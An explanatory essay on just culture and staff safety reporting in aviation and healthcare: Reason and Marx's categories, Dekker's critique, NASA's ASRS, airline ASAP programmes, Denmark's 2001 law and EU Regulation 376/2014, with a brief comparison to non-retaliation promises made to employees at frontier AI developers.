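# Just culture in aviation and non-retaliation commitments at frontier AI developers

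## What just culture is, and how it differs from whistleblower protection

Just culture is a workplace culture that does not punish people for honest errors in line with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Safety researchers developed the idea in the 1990s, largely with aviation in mind. Hospitals took it up after 2000, and the EU wrote it into law in Regulation 376/2014 on the reporting of aviation occurrences. It is meant to bring out mistakes and near misses that only the pilots, controllers or mechanics involved know about, since few of them will describe their own mistakes if they might lose their jobs for it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have since made their staff a similar-sounding but much narrower promise that nobody will suffer for raising a concern.

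### Why safety management depends on staff reports

Aviation regulators treat just culture as one part of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that controls work and promoting safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the international requirements in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. These requirements cover airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and airports. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the agency's Council adopted new text in June 2025, applicable from 26 November 2026. The third edition of ICAO's *Annex 19* (2025) has replaced the second. States may notify ICAO that their national rules differ, and an airline answers first to those national rules.

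The annex divides an SMS into four components:

- Safety policy, objectives and resources. Management commits itself in writing, names an accountable executive and a safety manager, and lays down how staff report. In the same policy it must state which behaviours it will not accept and when disciplinary action would not apply. This is where just culture enters the system.
- Safety risk management. The organisation looks for hazards, judges how likely and how severe their consequences are, and puts controls in place.
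- Safety assurance. Management measures whether the controls work, checks for new risks whenever the operation changes, and corrects the system.
- Safety promotion. Staff receive training, and management explains to them why it has introduced or changed a procedure.

Nobody can assess or control a hazard that nobody has found. Accidents expose hazards, but only after terrible harm. Machines can also help find them. British Airways, for example, scanned its flight recorders for events outside safe norms. A recorder shows what the aircraft did but much less about why the crew acted as they did, and the airline also sent pilots a confidential questionnaire about the human side of each incident.

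Some hazards leave no record. Sidney Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer holding two vials with the same yellow labels and yellow caps. One held a paralysing drug and the other the drug that reverses it, and the anaesthetist mistakenly gave a second dose of the paralysing drug. The patient was not harmed, so an audit of patient injuries would not have found the hazard. When the anaesthetist mentioned the mix-up to colleagues, they said they had made it too and knew the danger, but none had spoken out.

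Hospitals seem to have missed many errors in this way. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a guide for health care executives, cites the Harvard physician Lucian Leape's testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. ICAO says that reporting depends fundamentally on staff trusting that they will not be punished for acts in keeping with their training and experience. The UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, warns that safety culture is also vulnerable when staff believe their reports will not lead to action.

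### Reason's account of safety culture

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) divided safety culture into four parts. In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their errors and near misses. In a just culture, they trust management to treat them fairly, and they know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In a flexible culture, control can pass from the usual hierarchy to the experts on the spot in an emergency, and it returns afterwards. In a learning culture, the organisation can draw the right conclusions from its information and is willing to carry out reforms.

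Managers learn about hazards from staff reports, and whether staff report them depends on how the organisation handles blame. Reason (2000) later made this point to doctors in the *BMJ*, arguing that a reporting culture requires a just culture. Reason did not want a blame-free workplace, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working under the influence of drugs, are egregious, and an amnesty that covered them would lose the workforce's respect.

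Reason thought management could create such a culture on purpose, and he chose the word "engineering" deliberately. Drawing on the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, he argued that managers can rarely change the values of adults but can change an organisation's practices, and that its culture comes mostly from shared practices. If this is right, a written policy can start a reporting habit, provided management then acts on it.

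Reason's evidence came partly from British Airways. The airline told its crews in a standing order that it would not normally discipline anyone in response to a safety report, except for acts that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have committed. Filings more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of reports in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. These figures are encouraging, but there is no comparison airline, and filings under a new scheme tend to grow as staff get used to it. Reason also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce accidents. After the researchers trained workers to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, though no less frequent. So the evidence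 that protection brings in more information is stronger than the evidence that more information alone prevents accidents.

### Marx's three categories and the substitution test

A just culture needs a way to tell honest errors from conduct that deserves punishment. The scheme best known in American hospitals comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who came to health care from aviation. His 2001 guide used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. The scheme had three categories by the time of *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website. Stories about blood transfusion in the 2001 guide illustrate each category.

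Human error is inadvertent. For example, a technologist goes to the refrigerator for two units of blood that a patient has donated for their own use. A colleague interrupts with a question, and the technologist returns with two units from other donors. A computer warning catches the mistake. Punishing the technologist would achieve little, because the threat of punishment can't deter unintentional mistakes. It is more useful to change the procedure, for instance by having staff confirm the order again after any interruption.

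At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person believes to be safe or justified. For example, a hospital requires phlebotomists to label blood tubes at the bedside, but a patient is annoyed by the bright lights. So that the patient can have the lights off, the phlebotomist labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead, and also puts the patient's details on a stray tube that a nurse left there. The patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. For at-risk behaviour, Marx recommends coaching and changes to the system that make the shortcut less tempting.

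Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, a technologist on bad terms with the supervisor skips the required second check before releasing blood from the laboratory, and forges a colleague's initials to hide the omission. Marx would punish the technologist even though the blood turned out to be correct.

Marx would treat the forger more severely, even though the shortcut injured a patient and the forgery injured nobody, because under his model he judges the quality of a choice, not its outcome. Many employers have judged the outcome instead. One Texas hospital gave nurses points for medication errors, adding 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and could dismiss nurses who scored above 55. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed might score 10 to 20 points, while a conscientious nurse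 whose error killed a patient would score 80 or more.

For the hard middle cases, Reason recommends Neil Johnston's substitution test. The assessor imagines someone from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place, and asks whether that substitute, seeing events as they looked at the time, would probably have acted any differently. If not, blame is inappropriate. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same. In his full decision tree, the test comes only after questions about intention, drugs or alcohol, and whether the person knowingly broke a workable and correct procedure.

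Applied to the phlebotomist, the test depends on what other phlebotomists do with an irritated patient before breakfast. That is a fair way to judge one employee but a poor guide to whether the practice is safe, since a whole profession can drift into a bad habit. Marx put doctors' compliance with hand hygiene standards on ward rounds at close to 50%, so a doctor who skips hand hygiene would often pass the test. When an employee passes, investigators should go on to examine the practice itself.

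### Error protection and non-retaliation

Error protection and non-retaliation are promises to staff that are easy to confuse. Error protection means that people are not punished for a mistake they report. Non-retaliation is a promise, or a legal duty, not to harm someone because they raised a concern. It covers the act of reporting, but not any mistake described in the report.

Suppose the phlebotomist reports the mislabelled tube and adds that the whole shift labels at the nurses' station, with the supervisor's knowledge. In a hospital that promises only non-retaliation, managers may thank the phlebotomist for the report and then issue a formal warning for breaking the labelling rule. This doesn't break the promise, because the warning is for the labelling, not the report. In a hospital that promises only error protection, the phlebotomist gets no warning, but the supervisor, embarrassed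 by the second half of the report, may give the phlebotomist the worst shifts for a year without breaking the hospital's promise.

Whistleblower protection is a form of non-retaliation. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, internally, to an authority or to the public, and the report is typically about what other people have done. The colleague who told the supervisor about the forged initials is a whistleblower in this sense. That colleague made no mistake and so doesn't need error protection, but has good reason to fear hostility from the rest of the laboratory. The phlebotomist worries instead about being punished for their own conduct. A phlebotomist who expects a warning will probably say nothing or, as Marx suggests, claim to have followed the procedure exactly. An organisation that offers only non-retaliation can therefore expect to hear about misconduct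 and disagreements, but much less about the ordinary slips from which aviation learns.

The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration*, jointly signed by European aviation employers' associations and staff unions, contains both promises. Under one principle, organisations should assess whether a person's actions were in keeping with experience and training, whatever the outcome. The next principle protects reporters, and anyone else mentioned in a report, from adverse consequences.

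### Who draws the line?

Dekker objects to sorting acts into categories. He holds that culpability is a judgement people make afterwards, whereas guidance on just culture assumes that some acts are culpable in themselves and that an organisation need only mark the boundary clearly. In his view, the tests for culpability only require more judgements. Negligence means falling below a reasonable standard, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Asking whether a worker knowingly violated a procedure also requires a judgement. Staff adapt procedures all the time to get the work done, and calling this a violation assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong.

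One of Dekker's examples is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. The deaths could also be blamed on a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or on the hospital for giving the surgeon medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and whoever has the power to choose the explanation in effect draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

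Dekker therefore focuses on who judges an incident. A line manager may have caused the problem being judged, and a regulator may want to play down its own poor oversight. Courts are even worse for reporting. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. He advises organisations to have a safety department outside the line of management handle incidents, to involve the practitioner's peers in the decision, and to tell staff in advance what happens after a report.

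Defenders of the categories concede part of this. Marx told PSNet that nobody can simply proclaim what counts as reckless, because that depends on the local culture, but he does not conclude that the categories are useless. A hospital can declare that skipping a safety check before surgery is reckless if it enforces that rule every time, for surgeons as well as nurses. If it ignores violations, staff will notice and stop doing the check. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, also thinks the problem is in how the categories are applied. It says leaders can often define the three behaviours correctly while their personnel departments follow disciplinary procedures that contradict those definitions.

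The reply is sound but incomplete. Dekker accepts that organisations must make such judgements, and a manager who uses Marx's categories will at least ask about choices before asking about the damage. But the categories cannot reassure an employee who does not know who will apply them. ICAO requires an airline to state in its safety policy which behaviours are unacceptable, but does not require it to name who decides. The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration* goes further and asks each organisation to define the process for finding behaviour unacceptable, including who takes part.

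### The AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They publish safety frameworks, their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the EU, the AI Act places legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties, and its Measure 8.3, on risk culture, includes non-retaliation. An engineer who botches a safety test and reports the mistake is in much the same position as the phlebotomist. Non-retaliation protects the engineer from punishment for reporting, but the employer can still decide what to do about the botched test.

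## Confidential reporting by US pilots: ASRS and ASAP

US airline pilots can report their own mistakes through two voluntary programmes, both of which protect them from punishment for many of those mistakes. NASA runs the older one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), mostly with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Under the newer one, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, its pilots' union and the FAA handle reports together. The ASRS was created in response to a crash. Six weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar one.

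### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles because of the wind. At 7,000 feet, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for another route into the approach, from Front Royal to a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed that figure during the descent, discussed it with the crew, and decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800. The aircraft hit high ground about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew members, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

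The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that pilots had grown so used to radar guidance that they often did not know exactly where they were relative to the terrain. Its accident report (NTSB 2022, a later online copy) also describes the earlier near miss. In January 1974 an airline had started an internal scheme that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, identifies the airline as United. That October a crew reported through the scheme that they had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the same approach and had realised this only after landing.

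The airline contacted the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 nautical miles out and would watch flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the chart to several of its other pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent a warning notice to its own crews. There was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

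Linda Connell, a former director of the ASRS, gives a different account in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). She says United did tell the FAA, which replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. The investigators' account is probably more reliable because they wrote it soon after the event and in more detail.

Either way, the FAA already knew about the underlying confusion. TWA had written to the agency in July 1970 that pilots and controllers disagreed about what such clearances meant, and had called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, sent controllers a cautionary notice that December, and cancelled the notice the following June. A better channel for pilots' reports would therefore have solved only part of the problem. But witnesses told the NTSB that people were keeping other hazards from the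 FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment, and the witnesses asked for a reporting system with immunity.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA launched its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported promptly, except after crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pilots did not trust it. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper by Reynard, a director of the ASRS, attributes this to the FAA's role as enforcer, because people hesitate to describe their own errors to a body that can discipline them. Connell told AOPA that the programme had received no reports after six months, and that the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, had told the FAA that the reports could not go to the agency itself.

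NASA could not fine or ground anyone, and its researchers wanted data on human error. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. About 99% of the reporters gave their names.

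Both versions of the programme came with a waiver, so the change of recipient seems to have mattered a great deal. But Connell says the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strengthening the immunity. NASA gives much of the credit to an advisory committee of unions and industry groups, which helped design the system and then recommended it to their members. Pilots unsure whether to trust the new form could ask a union that had worked on it.

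### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, and over 99% now arrive electronically, according to a NASA filing. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts, usually with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They first check for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA. Both include the reporter's name.

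With other reports, an analyst may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why, which would be impossible if the form were anonymous from the start. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft, and a disguised airport often appears in the records as "ZZZ". Finally NASA destroys the original, leaving only an anonymous record. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over.

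Analysts combine reports about the same event and code the more useful ones for a public database, which held about 7% of all reports when AOPA described it. They do not investigate, and Reynard explains that they are allowed to check a story only with the person who sent it.

If a report describes a hazard that can be fixed, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that marked closed pavement and to move it closer to the runway edge. In another case, pilots complained of blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

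However, NASA cannot order anyone to act. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of ASRS's monthly newsletter, prints a controller's plea about Teterboro airport in New Jersey, where small aircraft that are not in radio contact cross the path of jets on final approach. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote.

Alerts have also become rarer relative to reports. NASA issued 130 alerts in the system's first three months, about one for every 11 reports. In June 2026 it issued 35 and received 11,992 reports, about one alert for every 343 reports. Most reporters today will never see an alert they can trace to their own report. They are more likely to see their contribution in the newsletter, *Callback*, where pilots read about one another's mistakes. Reynard thought such feedback was essential because most people would stop reporting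 if they saw no results. In his time, each returned strip came with a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*.

### The penalty waiver

Reynard distinguishes use immunity, which restricts what the FAA may do with a report, from transactional immunity, which spares the reporter a penalty for the event itself.

A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, provides the use immunity. It bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except where the information concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA can still pursue a pilot if it learns of the violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw it on radar. This is where the waiver matters. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F, the agency will impose neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension if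 the pilot meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

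The returned strip proves that the pilot met the last condition. Even if a pilot meets all four conditions and the FAA waives the penalty, it can still put a finding of violation on the pilot's record, which would rule out another waiver for five years. The circular does not extend the waiver to licence revocation. It also binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the event can discipline the pilot under its own rules. A separate programme covers air traffic controllers.

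"Inadvertent" means something narrower than "not deliberate". The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot's conduct was not deliberate, but the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, agreed with a judge that it was not inadvertent. The pilot therefore got no waiver. In just culture terms, the waiver covers human error but is much less dependable for a shortcut that seemed reasonable at the time.

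The original waiver was more generous. The FAA and the aviation community argued over it from 1976, and the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 with the agreement of the system's industry advisers. Reynard believed pilots would eventually have lost both the waiver and the reporting system if the broader version had stayed. Reynard also thought a scheme like this could conceivably start without transactional immunity, but never without use immunity.

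Some evidence suggests that pilots don't file reports only to get the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so the hope of a waiver can hardly explain them. Billings and colleagues noted that in the first three months, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether it held a report matching an event, and NASA had one in only 16 cases, so pilots in trouble with the FAA had seldom filed a report at that stage. Neither figure measures how many of the reports that do involve broken rules would disappear without the waiver.

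### Report counts and accident rates

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports, including 5,792 from airline and air taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants and 289 from mechanics.

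We can learn little from these numbers about how dangerous flying is. The June figures, for example, don't show that mechanics make few mistakes. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by flights or hours flown, and the authorities can count nearly all accidents because the law requires operators to report them. But the ASRS counts only the reports people choose to send, and NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe.

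The number of reports can change simply because air traffic does. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, which a NASA (2021) presentation attributes to the reduction in flights during the pandemic. Two pilots may also each report the same event, which inflates the total. Airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their internal programmes, so the total can rise when an airline connects its computers to NASA's, even if flight operations stay the same.

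Smaller programmes have the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP for charter and business operators, saw monthly reports drop from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives seasonal traffic and better safety performance as possible explanations, but acknowledges that members may simply have been reporting less. The count alone cannot show which explanation is right. For the full year, ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports of 1,458 events and says that the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue".

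### How ASAP works

The ASRS is open to everybody and removes airlines' names, which makes it a poor tool for an airline that wants to fix its own procedures. Airlines use ASAP for that instead. American Airlines and its pilots' union began the first ASAP in 1994, and many airlines now have separate programmes for pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew.

Each programme rests on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the union. An event review committee, with one member from each, reads the reports and decides whether to accept them and whether the employee needs to take any action, such as extra training. The members decide by consensus, meaning that all of them can accept the result, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree on a report that involves a possible violation, the FAA's member decides how to handle it.

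Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no enforcement action over the event as long as the employee completes any corrective action the committee has set. The airline also agrees not to base discipline on the report. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol, intentional falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise. Gilbert (2023) reported in *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* that the FAA has continued to advertise these protections.

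Dekker's question of who draws the line has an unusually concrete answer here, because a pilot knows before filing that three people will judge the report and that one of them represents the pilots.

NASA sees weaknesses in programmes of this kind. Staff may not be frank with an employer that worries about lawsuits, and a company may be tempted to hide information that would embarrass it or help its competitors. Other airlines learn nothing from the reports unless the airline shares them, as happened with United's warning in 1974. NASA has an interest in the comparison because it runs the national alternative, the ASRS, but it also notes that most airline programmes were already willing to share their data with the ASRS.

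### One altitude deviation, two programmes

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet. The first officer dials 10,000 into the autopilot by mistake, and the captain, busy with a radio call, doesn't catch it. At 10,600 feet the controller asks for their altitude. The crew climbs back to 11,000 feet. No other aircraft is near, but the controller tells them that the FAA may look into a possible deviation. Such errors are common. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) finds that altitude deviations and close encounters with other traffic together make up 31 to 33% of its reports every year.

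Both pilots file with the ASRS within 10 days. They send separate reports, as NASA (2021) advises for pilots involved in the same incident. An analyst might phone the first officer and learn that the two altitudes had come up in the same radio exchange. NASA returns the strips and merges the reports into one record. The FAA has heard about the event from the controller and can open a case without using the reports. It may find that both pilots violated a regulation. If they meet the other conditions, they can avoid a fine or suspension by showing their strips, but the findings stand.

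Both pilots also file with their airline's ASAP, which has a much shorter deadline, typically 24 hours after the end of the duty day. The committee reads the two accounts, agrees that the error was honest, and accepts both reports. It might ask the crew to review how they cross-check altitude settings. After they do, the FAA closes the matter without finding a violation, and the airline does not discipline them for what they wrote. If five other crews have made the same mistake, the committee can recommend that the airline change its procedure for all its pilots.

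If the captain had knowingly gone below 11,000 feet to save time, the waiver would not apply, and the committee could reject the report because the descent showed an intentional disregard for safety.

Pilots therefore have good reason to use both. ASAP gives the fuller protection and can change the airline's procedures. The ASRS report is a backup in case the committee rejects the ASAP one, and it doesn't depend on the airline and the union staying on good terms.

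### When airlines and unions fell out

That last point became important between 2006 and 2008, when pilots' ASAP programmes lapsed at Delta, Comair, US Airways and American. American's programme ended in October 2008, after 14 years, because the company and the Allied Pilots Association could not agree on renewal terms. The disputes were largely about discipline. Unions wanted firmer guarantees that airlines would not punish pilots over events they had reported, while managers wanted to keep their power to act on serious misconduct.

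American's pilots could still file with NASA and claim the FAA's waiver, but they no longer had the joint committee or the airline's promise. The airline had lost its best source of first-hand accounts from the cockpit. American and the union agreed on new terms in 2009 and restarted the programme. That June, a few months after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, the FAA urged airlines and unions without such a programme to set one up.

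American's programme was the oldest in the country, and its pilots had been reporting through it for more than a decade. It still ended once the airline and the pilots' union stopped trusting each other over discipline. But the union's power to withdraw from the programme gave the airline a reason to keep its word.

### What the FAA's SMS rule requires

ASAP is voluntary, but companies that the FAA requires to have a safety management system must have some form of confidential reporting. The rule, 14 CFR Part 5, has applied to scheduled airlines since 2018. In 2024 the FAA extended it to charter and commuter operators, some air tour companies, and certain firms that design and build aircraft, including Boeing. Charter and commuter operators have until May 2027 to comply.

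A covered company must run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards, issues, concerns, occurrences and incidents, and can propose improvements, "without concern of reprisal for reporting". Its safety policy must set out what it requires of employees who find a hazard, and define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for disciplinary action. The FAA exempts one-person operations from these provisions.

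The words about reprisal are a non-retaliation clause, but Part 5 does not similarly protect an employee from punishment for an honest mistake described in the report. The company must state which conduct it will punish, but it can decide this without the agreement of a union or an FAA official. An airline can meet the reporting requirement through ASAP, which also gives its pilots error protection. A charter company can meet it with only a confidential inbox, even if its policy lets managers discipline a pilot who reports entering the wrong altitude.

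## Reporter protection in European aviation law: Denmark and Regulation 376/2014

EU law protects staff who report their own mistakes more fully than the FAA's rule does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, bars employers from penalising staff for what they or their colleagues report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or something close to gross negligence. It also limits what public authorities may do with the reports. Denmark passed a similar law in 2001. Its air traffic controllers had been reporting very little before then, so the Danish figures are a useful test of whether legal protection increases reporting.

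### Denmark's law of 2001

In the 1990s Danish pilots reported safety problems to the aviation regulator, but in 1997 the regulator had to disclose the contents of reports under the freedom of information act. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

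Air traffic controllers also feared prosecution. Some had been prosecuted over losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association said on prime-time television that controllers were not reporting such events because they feared punishment and publicity. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and on 3 May 2001 parliament unanimously passed the resulting bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001).

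Denmark's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, describes legal changes that made it an offence not to report, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and barred prosecutors from bringing a case based on a person's own report. To get this immunity, a person had to report within 72 hours. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of airlines, regulators and unions, the immunity did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Gross negligence also remained punishable.

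The first relevant trial came in late 2002. A private pilot had taken off with too little fuel, landed in a cornfield and reported it. Prosecutors began with the report, but during the trial it became clear that they could not rely on it. They built the case on other evidence, and the court fined the pilot. The Danish law, like the regulation behind the American ASRS, therefore protected the contents of reports but did not guarantee that reporters would avoid a penalty for the event.

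Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers, applied the same principle to its own staff. A controller's report went into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators could open. They gave managers the controller's name only if the report pointed to diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. Managers could still retrain controllers or take them off duty, but only for safety reasons, not as punishment.

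### How much reporting rose

The system opened on 15 August 2001, and Naviair received 20 reports from controllers within 24 hours. The Global Aviation Information Network, drawing on an account by Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, puts the first year's total at 980, up from 15 the year before.

That is a 65-fold rise, but the two years are not comparable. Before the change, controllers reported only losses of separation. Afterwards they also had to report runway incursions, departures from clearances and procedures, and failures of radar and communications equipment. Losses of separation, which controllers had to report under both systems, are a fairer comparison. Reports of them rose roughly threefold, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The Network presents the 40 to 50 figure as the first year's, but it was the annual rate two years after the change.

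A threefold rise in reports is still impressive, because controllers had been punished for these events. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in two years, so controllers had probably not been reporting more than half of their losses of separation.

Other figures are consistent with this. Denmark told ICAO that reports from pilots had risen by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 24% concerned air traffic. That is roughly 870, close to Naviair's 980 for a slightly different period. By late March 2007 the total had reached 20,722, and Christensen gives an average of 308 a month, with no month below 205 or above 444. If the initial rise had come only from the scheme's novelty, the numbers would probably have dropped within a year or two.

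### What besides the law may explain the rise

Parliament made reporting compulsory and protected reporters at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the total which change mattered more. Reports of losses of separation are slightly more informative. Controllers already had to report these incidents, so a new duty cannot explain why the reports tripled, although the threat of a fine for not reporting might have contributed.

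The increase in pilots' reports is weaker evidence, because the forced disclosures of 1997 had already reduced reporting. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 level. The law would then have mostly repaired the damage done by disclosure, which would still be evidence for confidentiality but would not show that pilots had become more open than they were before 1997.

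Naviair's managers wrote to every controller about the new system, and investigators held briefings at which controllers asked whether they could trust it and why they should do more paperwork. The investigators generally stayed qualified as working controllers, which helped their credibility. Naviair started with two investigators, but they were too few to answer everyone who reported, so it built a department of six investigators and recording specialists. Reporters heard back when their report arrived and again when the analysis was finished. Twice a year, controllers met in groups to discuss recent events, with radar replays where possible.

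The controllers' association had also asked for the law, so controllers who doubted the regulator's motives could see that their own representatives wanted it. American pilots who had doubts about the ASRS could similarly ask a union that had helped design it.

Sweden's experience makes it even harder to credit the law alone for Danish reporting. Sweden had about as much civil air traffic as Denmark, but its law let journalists obtain controllers' reports and prosecutors use them against the controllers. Swedish controllers still filed about 1,000 reports a year, through a system that had run for more than 15 years. In 2000 a television network broadcast a recording of a controller misunderstanding a pilot's urgent call. Controllers were furious, but the system survived. It seems that staff with long experience of fair treatment can keep reporting without legal immunity. Danish controllers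 had the opposite experience, so they probably needed a change in the law before they could believe any promise from Naviair.

The reports led to changes. In October 2001 a Scandinavian Airlines jet collided on the runway at Milan's Linate airport with a business jet that had entered without clearance. Naviair checked its new files and found that staff had already reported 40 runway incursions in Denmark. A task force found that Danish airports, too, had ambiguous signs and lighting, and these were corrected where possible. The regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen shows runway incursions in private aviation falling from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Total reporting stayed fairly steady over the period, so the fall may well reflect safer flying and not just less reporting.

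### What Regulation 376/2014 protects

A 2003 directive already required EU member states to collect reports, but it did not cover companies' own reporting systems. Regulation 376/2014 covers both national and company systems. It requires pilots in command, controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers, ground handlers and some others to report listed events within 72 hours. Companies must also accept voluntary reports from anyone else, and the same protections apply to these reports.

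Article 2(12) defines just culture in the usual terms and covers "front-line operators or other persons", so an engineer in an office can benefit as well as a pilot. The standard for judging people's conduct depends on their own experience and training, which should help a newcomer who was never taught the procedure. The definition itself gives staff no rights, and their protection comes from Article 16.

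Under paragraph 6 of that article, governments must not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law if they know about it only because someone reported it. They could still act if they also learned of the event from outside the reporting system, for instance from a passenger who complained to the police. The UK CAA had made its pilots and engineers almost the same promise years earlier, as the Global Aviation Information Network records.

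Paragraph 7 applies when a disciplinary or administrative case does go ahead, for example to suspend a licence. The authorities may not use information from the report against the person who filed it or anyone mentioned in it. Governments may, but need not, extend this protection to civil and criminal cases.

Paragraph 9 binds employers, and the FAA's rule has no equivalent provision. Employers may not subject employees or contracted staff who file a report, or who are mentioned in one, to "any prejudice" on the basis of the information the reporter supplied. This gives error protection the force of law, so if a first officer enters the wrong altitude and reports it, the airline may not issue a warning based on that report. The words "any prejudice" seem broad enough to include worse shifts or a missed promotion as well as dismissal. A separate law, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, covers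 retaliation against people who report breaches.

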